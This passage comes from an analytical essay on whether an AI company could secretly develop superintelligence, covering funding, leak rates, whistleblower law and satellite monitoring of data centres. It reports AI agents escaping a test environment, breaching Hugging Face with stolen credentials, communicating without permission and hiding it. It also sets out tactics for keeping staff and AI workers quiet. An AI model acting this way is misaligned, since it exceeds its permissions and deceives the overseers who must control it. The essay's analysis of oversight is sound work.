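Yet the listing gives outside shareholders less power than it seems to. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders' special class of shares will let them largely run the company indefinitely. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. If the founders held a model back, investors could sell their shares but probably couldn't force its release.

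The company could also afford to wait. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it would have had about $212 billion afterwards. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion. At that rate, it could pay its bills for three and a half years without selling anything. The adjusted figure may leave out some costs, and the commitments mean spending will rise steeply. If costs quadrupled, the money would last just under a year.

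Financing is a weaker objection to a secret intelligence explosion than it once was. In 2025, Parikh found it the most confusing part of the scenario. He guessed that a secret intelligence explosion might cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, and wondered whether private investors would pay for it without seeing the best models. The largest privately funded projects he could find included a $54 billion gas development. Anthropic alone now has about twice the top of his range. The need for money makes several years of secrecy hard to sustain, but it is much less of an obstacle to six months.

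### Staff and competitors

Public products help companies hire, Parikh argues, because good researchers can earn a decent salary almost anywhere, and working on something famous also gives them status. This reason to release products weakens as AI does more of the research and the company needs fewer new people. Founders' tastes matter too. Parikh thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta like launching things in public, though they might change their minds in an intelligence explosion.

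Close competitors are probably the strongest incentive to release. Hiscott and colleagues report that by 21 July 2026, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta had all recently launched new models. PitchBook puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months. Taken literally, that means a company that waits three months before selling a better model loses between 16% and 29% of its lead. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic expected in June that many other companies might have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

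Even if companies withhold their best systems, the public can still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best ones come from China and are some months behind the leading American models, and no American company can withdraw them. A reader who replied to Parikh argued that slightly worse systems are often cheap and good enough, which reduces what a company can earn from being ahead. A company that expected to earn little from a lead would have less reason to invest in one secretly, but it would also lose less money by keeping its best model off the market.

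Competition can lead a company either to release its best model or to withhold it. A company competing for this year's customers wants to sell the model quickly, but one that thinks it is competing to build superintelligence first wants to use its chips for research and hide its progress from rivals.

### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is the clearest case of a company funded by investors without a public product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI's one goal is to build a safe superintelligence, and it calls its approach "scale in peace", according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). For two years it published no research, and its website had little more than a short mission statement and a recruitment page.

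Investors funded SSI despite this silence. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, then another $2 billion in 2025 at $32 billion. It had no revenue and didn't intend to sell anything soon. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) puts the total raised before July 2026 at $7 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia invested that month, reportedly another $5 billion. Only 33 people listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn. SSI said Nvidia's money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, as Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

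Nvidia made the deal after looking closely at SSI's highly secret research. So a company can raise money without telling the public anything, as long as it can privately show a few investors what it has.

This is only a partial answer, though. Even with Nvidia's reported $5 billion, SSI has raised about $12 billion, less than a tenth of what Anthropic had raised before its listing. Its investors were also betting on Sutskever's reputation, which few founders could match, and there is no public evidence that SSI has a frontier model. Its backers also spoke publicly. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at one of SSI's investors, then posted that he had access to an unnamed new model that would be the most important release of the year. Globes also expected a launch in *SSI could be set to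 unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), but none seems to have followed.

### What would tip the balance

Parikh thought a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible". Since then, the financial obstacle has shrunk and the value of internal use has grown, so the incentives for one look stronger than in 2025. Better research judgment in AI systems would strengthen these incentives most, because a developer could then use extra chips to generate good ideas as well as to do the work.

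The size of the lead matters nearly as much. A company three months ahead of a rival that releases everything can hide its advances from the public for about three months, however secretive it is. To hide them for longer, it would need a longer lead or rivals that also held back. Rivals might hold back without any agreement if each found its new models too dangerous to sell, or if each decided that research was worth more than customers.

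The US government could also order all American companies to keep their strongest models internal. No company would then lose customers to another by complying, so the main commercial reason for release would largely disappear. Foreign and open-weight models would still compete, but they would be some months behind. The government would probably need a frightening discovery to justify such an order, and the encryption findings may already have prompted a narrower request of the same kind.

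## Could the people involved keep it secret?

The people involved could probably keep superintelligence secret for some months if there were only a few hundred of them. Keeping it secret for years would be much harder, because staff at AI companies talk to reporters, and because rivals would develop superintelligence too. Governments have kept technical secrets for decades, though under conditions that AI companies don't share.

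### Three government secrets

The US Army took over work on the atomic bomb in 1942. At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, and most of them knew only their own task. Many workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned what they had been making from the news about Hiroshima. Officials hid the cost, eventually about $2 billion, in the Army's budget. They told seven congressional leaders about the project in 1944, and almost everyone else in Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Harry Truman got his first full briefing nearly two weeks after he became president. The AI Futures Project suggests that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress because they feared Congress would cut off the money.

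The Soviet Union learned about the atomic bomb work before the American public did. Soviet spies had reports on British bomb research in 1941, and by early 1944 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who came to America with the British team, was passing on information about the American work. The American public found out on 6 August 1945, when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

Britain's code-breaking agency, GCHQ, kept a much smaller secret for much longer. In 1970, James Ellis had the idea for public-key cryptography. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the one now called RSA, and Malcolm Williamson found a way to agree on a key over an open line in 1974. GCHQ told the NSA but not the public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976, and three researchers at MIT announced RSA the next year. Diffie heard a rumour about GCHQ and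 visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis told him very little. RSA was already protecting payments all over the web when GCHQ acknowledged the work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

The NSA's secret was an attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference affects the output, which can reveal the key. IBM's researchers discovered the method by 1974 while designing DES, the cipher that became the US standard. The NSA already knew about it and wanted IBM to keep quiet. IBM designed DES to resist the attack but couldn't explain its choices, so many outside cryptographers suspected that the NSA had built in a weakness. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990 and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had designed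 it to do so.

| Secret | Who knew | Leak | Independent rediscovery | Official disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb project, from 1942 | About 125,000 workers at the peak, of whom far fewer knew the purpose | To the Soviet Union within about 18 months | Unclear, because the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, copied the American design | After 3 years |
| Public-key cryptography, from 1970 | Three inventors and an unknown number of colleagues and NSA staff | Rumours after 12 years | After 6 years for the idea; less than 4 for RSA | After 27 years |
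| Differential cryptanalysis, by 1974 | A few IBM designers and an unknown number of NSA staff | None known | After about 16 years | After about 20 years, by an IBM designer |

Small groups of loyal people kept both cryptographic secrets until outsiders made the same discoveries. In AI, outsiders should catch up much sooner, since several companies are trying to build the same thing with similar methods. Anthropic and OpenAI found their encryption weaknesses within months of each other.

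But rediscovery informs the public only if the second discoverer publishes. In 1974, IBM rediscovered something the NSA already knew, and the agency kept it quiet for another 16 years by talking to one company. The pause the NSA reportedly requested in autumn 2026 would have worked similarly, but with two or three companies.

GCHQ and NSA staff often spent whole careers under official secrecy, while AI researchers move between rival companies and argue about their work on social media.

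### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how long a secret can last. He wanted to show that people could not have faked the Moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer, because too many of them would have had to stay silent.

Grimes assumes that each insider has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing the secret in any year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If *N* people know the secret, the chance that it is out after *t* years is

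L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here φ is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks in a given year. To estimate *p*, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed. He assumed each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, then solved the formula for *p*.

In the PRISM scandal, 30,000 insiders kept an NSA internet surveillance programme secret for six years, until Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. That gives a rate of about 4 leaks per million insiders per year. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate. The FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which 500 insiders kept secret for six years, gives a rate of 245 per million, 60 times as high.

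With 300 insiders and the lowest leak rate, the chance of a leak within a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^300, or about 0.12%.

| Insiders | Leak rate | Within 6 months | Within 1 year | Within 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | Lowest (PRISM) | 0.06% | 0.12% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | Lowest (PRISM) | 0.6% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 300 | Highest (FBI) | 3.5% | 7% | 30% |
| 3,000 | Highest (FBI) | 23% | 41% | 93% |

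Taken at face value, these figures mean that 300 people could almost certainly keep a secret for six months, and 3,000 people probably could.

Grimes's estimates deserve little trust. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes had only three cases and guessed the number of insiders in each. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 people had known, the same calculation would give a leak rate 100 times higher. Robbins also objects that the lowest rate implies people are implausibly discreet.

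Grimes deliberately chose high head counts to favor the conspirators, so that his conclusion would hold even for unusually discreet people. That was sensible for his purpose, but when the question is whether an AI company could keep a secret, the resulting low leak rate makes secrecy look easier than it probably is.

Grimes's sample also biases the estimate in the other direction. All three secrets in it came out through insiders, and a sample with no secrets that held makes people look more likely to leak than they are. Including the two cryptographic cases would have lowered the estimate. Grimes acknowledged the problem but thought his other choices more than made up for it.

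Readers also found a mathematical error within days. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that the formula fails when the number of insiders changes over time. Grimes's curves showed the chance that a secret had already been exposed falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the formula five weeks after publication, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected version. The error doesn't affect groups of constant size, so it doesn't change the figures in the table.

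The corrected formula still caps φ at 1, because φ is a probability, so it gives even a secret known to a million people a 61% chance of lasting six months. Replacing φ with *N* × *p*, the expected number of leaks per year, removes this cap. The change makes little difference for small groups, but for 3,000 people at the FBI rate, it raises the chance of a leak within a year from 41% to 52%.

### How much do AI companies leak?

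Staff at AI companies seem much less discreet than either rate implies. In a single week of February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired a safety executive (Tech Brew, 2026). Later that year, The New York Times learned that two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Constantin (2026), the executives answered that slower testing would have delayed the launch. In November, more than two dozen people talked to Axios about unreleased models.

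Counting leaks does not show how often secrets leak, because nobody knows how many secrets the companies kept. A better comparison is a secret technology-company project whose size and duration are known. The AI Futures Project mentions two at Google: its work on the Pentagon's Maven system, and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Google began Dragonfly in the spring of 2017, and a few hundred employees reportedly knew about it. The Intercept exposed it about sixteen months later, in August 2018.

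Suppose 300 people knew about Dragonfly and that, like Grimes's cases, it had reached a 50% chance of exposure when it came out. The simpler *N* × *p* version then gives about 1,700 leaks per million people per year, seven times the FBI rate. At that rate, a secret known to 300 insiders would have a 23% chance of leaking within six months, and one known to 3,000 would have a 93% chance. This estimate rests on one case, and some of the people who knew about Dragonfly thought it was wrong, which makes a leak more likely. Still, the culture around Dragonfly was probably closer to an AI company's than the NSA's or the FBI's is.

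On this estimate, a company would probably fail to keep the secret for half a year if its whole research staff could see the newest model's results, but would probably succeed if it told only a tenth as many people.

The companies have also kept some secrets well. OpenAI's AI agents took over a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew about it for months (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Independent researchers, not an employee, eventually revealed it. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained to OpenAI that a series of rogue agent attacks seemed broader than the company had acknowledged, partly because researchers had since discovered nearly 20,000 posts. The encryption findings also stayed private for months, although people at two companies and several government agencies knew.

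Reporters seem to hear about quarrels, firings and fears sooner than technical facts. People may leak mainly when they are upset. If so, a company whose staff were proud of a superintelligent system and not worried about it might keep the secret longer than one that had just disbanded its safety team.

### When most of the workers are AI systems

Estimates based on past projects assume that an important secret project needs many people. In *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, Parikh expects this to stop being true in an intelligence explosion, because AI systems would do most of the work. A very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers with enormous computing budgets.

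Parikh asks the reader to imagine working on a secret military project in North Korea. You can't leave the site for years. Guards interrogate you regularly, someone monitors every conversation, and the news you get about the rest of the project may be false. A human research team would work badly under these conditions, and most companies couldn't impose them on people. Similar conditions are easy to impose on AI workers. An AI system can't go home or meet a journalist. Its operators can store and read everything it writes and erase its memory after each task. The AI system has no legal rights that would prevent this.

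The company would still have to manage its remaining human staff. Parikh suggests several ways:

- It could replace many of its researchers, especially junior ones, and move them to other teams so that outsiders don't notice a wave of departures. If it fired them instead, it could say that it wanted a smaller, more talented workforce.
- AI systems could watch all internal computer use for signs of a leak, and profile employees so that likely whistleblowers never join the sensitive projects.
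- Each employee could have an AI assistant that knows more than the employee does. It would pass on secret information only when a task required it, so people could work efficiently without seeing the whole picture.

In the Dragonfly estimate, cutting the number of insiders from 300 to 30 lowers the chance of a leak within six months from 23% to under 3%. Kokotajlo expects about 30 people to be responsible for checking whether a secret AGI is trustworthy. The company would have chosen them for loyalty, which should make them less likely to leak than a typical insider, but they would also know the most and have the clearest reason to be alarmed.

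One of Parikh's reviewers doubted that a company could reorganise itself this way, because AI companies tend to respect what their employees want and big organisations change slowly. Parikh found this reasonable but thought determined senior leaders could still do it.

In the discussion under the post, one reader argued that the evidence so far was mostly against secrecy. The reader also thought that if only one or two companies were capable of an intelligence explosion, other countries would know which ones to watch and could concentrate on policing them. That would help a government know where to look, but it would help less with finding out what is happening inside a company if the government can't send anyone in.

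A bigger problem for Parikh's argument is that AI workers may not be discreet. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents communicated with each other without permission that summer and tried to hide what they had done. If a company relied on workers like these to keep a secret, they could draw attention to it by attacking someone else's servers. Parikh concedes part of this in a footnote, noting that a complete record of what an AI system does is not the same as understanding it.

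Better monitoring would reduce this risk. Constantin reports that OpenAI said in October that its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the Hugging Face breach. The same tools would make it easier to keep an AI workforce quiet.

An AI system might also blow the whistle. The AI Futures Project asks whether developers should want a system to alert the public or the government if the people in charge seemed to have been corrupted. A company planning a secret intelligence explosion would have a reason to train its systems not to do this.

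### Would anyone believe a whistleblower?

An employee who decided to speak would then have to convince people. Parikh imagines a researcher who posts online that the intelligence explosion has started and describes what they have just seen. If the researcher writes that the company's AI can greatly speed up research or design biological weapons, many readers will take it for the usual hype. Parikh thinks people would be slightly more likely to believe a claim that the AI has already harmed someone.

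When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he hoped to be more convincing from outside because warnings "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry", as Fortune (2024) reported. That year, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few details the signatories gave. If the agreements were as strict as the signatories said, they would also have prevented them from sharing details that could have made the letter more persuasive.

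By 2026, insiders had a much bigger audience. In September, the researcher Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. The resignation letter got more than 100 million views within days and led three senators who disagreed about AI to back the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). *Gambling with our lives* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that Coxon said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Reuters' *AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes other lawmakers calling for new rules. Leading Democrats did the same after the Axios report in November, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026).

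*Panic-inducing* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" to AI. Anthropic was about to list its shares, so a suspicious listener could treat his warning as advertising. A junior researcher would have less to gain from giving a warning, but would also know less about what the company was doing.

Coxon's claim was also easier to believe than a claim that a particular company has a superintelligent system. A researcher's fear is persuasive if the researcher seems sincere and knows the field, but a sincere employee could still be wrong about what the company has built.

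A reader who replied to Parikh listed evidence that might settle the question. A whistleblower could bring the results of the model's research, logs of it working on hard problems by itself, internal papers explaining the breakthrough, or enough internal correspondence. The reader worried that a company could discredit such leaks in advance by arranging a steady supply of false ones. Another participant had become a little more optimistic about whistleblowers after the discussion, and advised people in sensitive jobs to decide beforehand what they would need to see, whom they would contact and what evidence would convince that person.

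Correspondence and logs are weaker evidence than they were a few years ago, because a language model can forge thousands of pages of them. Results that anyone can check are better evidence. If a whistleblower published the factors of a very large number that mathematicians had failed to factor, a reader could confirm them on a laptop in a second. But unreleased models had already settled long-open mathematical problems by late 2026, so another result of that kind would show only that the company had a model at least that good. To show that a system was superintelligent, the whistleblower would need to publish strong results in many unrelated fields, or get access to the system for a tester whom outsiders trusted.

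A second insider who independently confirmed the story would help a lot, as would a regulator with the power to demand the original records. Both kinds of confirmation take time, and if the transition lasted only a few months, it might end while people were still arguing about whether the documents were genuine.

### What whistleblower law protects

In the United States, the law mainly protects employees who tell the authorities, and gives much less protection to those who tell the public.

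California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to the government, law enforcement or inside the company. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted by Nolan, explains that the state does not protect employees who go to the press or a private group. He thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside AI safety organisations.

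In January 2026, a California law, SB 53, added protection for AI company employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act, and the largest developers must offer an anonymous internal channel.

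This added protection doesn't cover most ordinary researchers, who might be the first to see a leap in capability. Reporting the leap alone may not qualify either. Having a superintelligent model is not in itself an offence, so an employee would have to show reasonable grounds for thinking that the system was dangerous.

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for AI companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. It could protect them if they reported that the company had misled investors about what its models could do. Another law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed broader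 protection for AI workers in 2025. If the government classified the project, staff could still report to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but they could be imprisoned for talking to a reporter.

The European Union gives whistleblowers more protection. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of EU law internally or to an authority, and since August 2026 that includes breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public, for example if they reported a breach first and nobody took proper action, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. An engineer in Paris could rely on the directive, but it would probably do little for one in San Francisco. If the whole transition to superintelligence takes six months, a three-month wait would also use up half of it.

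In Kokotajlo's scenario, if the White House already supports the project, an employee who alerts a federal agency may be telling people who already know about it. The AI Futures Project expects the White House to help suppress or discredit the whistleblower. A state attorney general would be more independent but might have trouble getting classified information.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

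Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led the programme that prepares formal arguments that a model is safe.

OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called their conduct a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Constantin writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

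The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. ABC News reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

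In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to the press. They write that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

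Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a rule about how to communicate without revealing anything important. OpenAI has secrets to protect from thieves, and it can't check what employees have shared if the messages delete themselves. But safety researchers can't get useful advice from outside experts without telling them something, and OpenAI had invited some of those experts in. Outsiders can't decide between the accounts because neither side has published what the three researchers shared. Nolan thought the three probably wouldn't qualify for legal protection as whistleblowers, based on what was known that week.

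Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, calling the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asking the company to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

The case matters for secrecy even though nobody has suggested that the three revealed a hidden superintelligent system or tried to. Safety researchers who work with outside groups are among the few people who could warn independent experts early, while still having evidence at hand. The dismissals give others in that position good reason to say less or speak anonymously. Less than eight weeks later, more than two dozen people talked to Axios, none under their own names.

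## Would computing power, money or results give it away?

Outsiders would probably notice the data centres for a superintelligent system, often more than a year before the system existed, but they couldn't see what the chips were doing. Investors would mostly react after someone told them about the system. The best outward evidence of a system's ability is a result that anyone can check, but a company that wanted secrecy could choose not to publish one.

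### Measuring a data centre from above

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI uses this equipment to estimate the size of large data centres. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media posts, then study satellite images, permits and company disclosures.

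The researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. From this they estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and therefore how much power the site can use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a whole site typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computers, so a 130-megawatt site has about 100 megawatts of computers. They then work out which chips the owner could have installed and convert the power into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

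TechSpot reports that the estimates can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn, and that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news story, rumour or database. The largest sites are much harder to miss, since one gigawatt can power around a million American homes.

Chip sales provide a separate check. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Smuggled chips are harder to count. Stewart (2026), in the October *Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be 100,000 chips, enough to fill one of China's largest AI data centres.

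### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good example of how much the images can show. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so it probably doesn't contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers. Water vapour over one building and coloured "ghosts" around moving fans suggested that some of these buildings were running.

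Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four were in use. They combined the opening dates with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months between sale and installation, to estimate a total of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. That is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The uncertainty in Horinger's estimate alone puts the figure between about 3% and 12%. Even 12% would leave a very large gap, which makes it less likely that China has secretly concentrated as much computing power in one place as the US has. But this compares only one site in each country. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and a developer could divide its work among several.

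Construction also gives outsiders plenty of notice. Builders began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. American sites grow faster. Epoch AI found that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a six-month-old ranking of sites may already be out of date.

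### Why the building doesn't show what runs inside

A data centre's cooling equipment looks the same whether the chips are running experiments, training a new model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI can't always tell who is using the chips either. It estimates that a Google site in Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user.

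In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that the AI company xAI had built for itself, and part of Colossus 2. The chips, buildings and fans could stay the same even though a different frontier developer would be using them. People learned about the change from news of the contract.

In *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, Parikh adds that most of the construction would happen before an intelligence explosion began. A company could build a data centre for customers, truthfully announce this, and later give the chips to AI researchers. Outsiders would then have known about the capacity for years without any warning that its purpose would change.

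An electricity supplier might see slightly more. Customers' use of AI rises and falls with the working day, while AI systems doing research would work through the night. But companies can fill quiet hours with training and experiments, so steady electricity demand wouldn't be very suspicious.

### Counting hidden AI researchers

Parikh suggests that someone might notice that a company has far more computing power than its public products need, but expects this to be very hard. One reason is that AI companies already have a lot of computing power left over after serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

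An outsider could estimate the number of hidden AI researchers like this:

AI researchers = (total chips − chips for customers) × share running AI researchers × AI researchers per chip

The example below uses a company loosely modelled on Anthropic in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates, partly from an internal OpenAI memo about its rival, that Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Three million H100-equivalents is therefore a reasonable middle figure for late 2026. If serving customers took 30% of that, it would use about 0.9 million.

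The next input is the share of the remaining chips that runs AI researchers, rather than training models or running human-designed experiments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July. The 12% may include experiments the AI systems started, so it isn't quite the same quantity, but it is the closest published figure.

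For the last input, suppose a chip can produce 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second and an AI researcher needs 50, so each chip runs two researchers. Both numbers are assumptions, and the true values depend heavily on the size of the model and how much reasoning it does.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | AI researchers if only this input changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total chips, in H100-equivalents | 2 million | 3 million | 4 million | 264,000 to 744,000 |
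| Chips for customers | 0.6 million | 0.9 million | 1.5 million | 360,000 to 576,000 |
| Share of the rest running AI researchers | 5% | 12% | 50% | 210,000 to 2.1 million |
| AI researchers per chip | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 50,000 to 5 million |

The middle figures give 2.1 million × 12% × 2, or about 500,000 AI researchers. The total would be 5,000 if the errors in the inputs all lowered it, and 34 million if they all raised it. Errors that large rarely all push the total in the same direction, but even if they are independent, the likely range is roughly 35,000 to 7 million.

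Satellite images help estimate only the total number of chips, which causes much less of the uncertainty than the last two inputs. Even with a perfect count, an outsider couldn't tell whether the chips were running a modest team of AI researchers or a workforce larger than any company has ever employed.

The number of AI researchers each chip can run also changes quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, so an outsider using last year's ratio of agents to computing power would miss over two-fifths of the agents.

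The subtraction is less reliable when a company uses most of its chips for customers. If products needed 2.7 million of the 3 million chips, 300,000 would be left over. Overestimating the total by 10% would double the apparent remainder, and underestimating it by 10% would reduce the remainder to zero. A secretive company could exploit this by serving small, efficient models while outsiders assumed its products needed far more chips, as Parikh also mentions.

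The number of agents also doesn't measure their ability. Half a million agents that choose poor experiments, as the agents in the published tests did, could be less dangerous than 5,000 that choose good ones.

#### Asking the company instead

Companies have the missing figures and could publish them. In September 2026, Anthropic released measurements that included how it divides its computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. If the share going to AI-driven research jumped from 12% to 60% over a few months, that would be a much clearer warning than anything visible from a satellite.

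A single week's figure can't show such a jump. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job and publish a breakdown of their computing use, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They think their basic method would be too easy to cheat, because a company could label capability research as something else or use chips outside the reported total. They estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra checks. That would be much better than the calculation above, though the breakdown would measure a company's effort to improve its models, not how good they had become.

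Even good data on computing power would leave room for argument. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have added research chips as its researchers became more productive. Tadepalli uses a model much like Cotra's, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

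Tripling the research chips speeds up progress by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.64, even if the AI and the staff don't improve. So someone who saw research speed up would still need to work out how much of the change came from better AI.

### What the accounts show

Since its listing, Anthropic has had to publish regular accounts. If a company moved from human researchers to AI ones, its accounts would probably show its computing bill rising, its staff costs falling or no longer growing, and the company earning less for each dollar spent on computing because more chips were doing research.

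Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 fit this pattern. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that computing cost the company $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the previous quarter. Personnel costs fell from $1.857 billion to $1.711 billion.

The company had more ordinary explanations. It had bought $5 billion of the computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. Staff costs had fallen because some share options had fully vested. These explanations are plausible and consistent with the figures. But a company in the early months of a quiet transition could give the same explanations, and an investor would have trouble telling the difference.

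Investors would also have to wait to learn about January's spending until mid-May, because American companies generally publish quarterly figures about 40 days after the quarter ends.

### Interest rates

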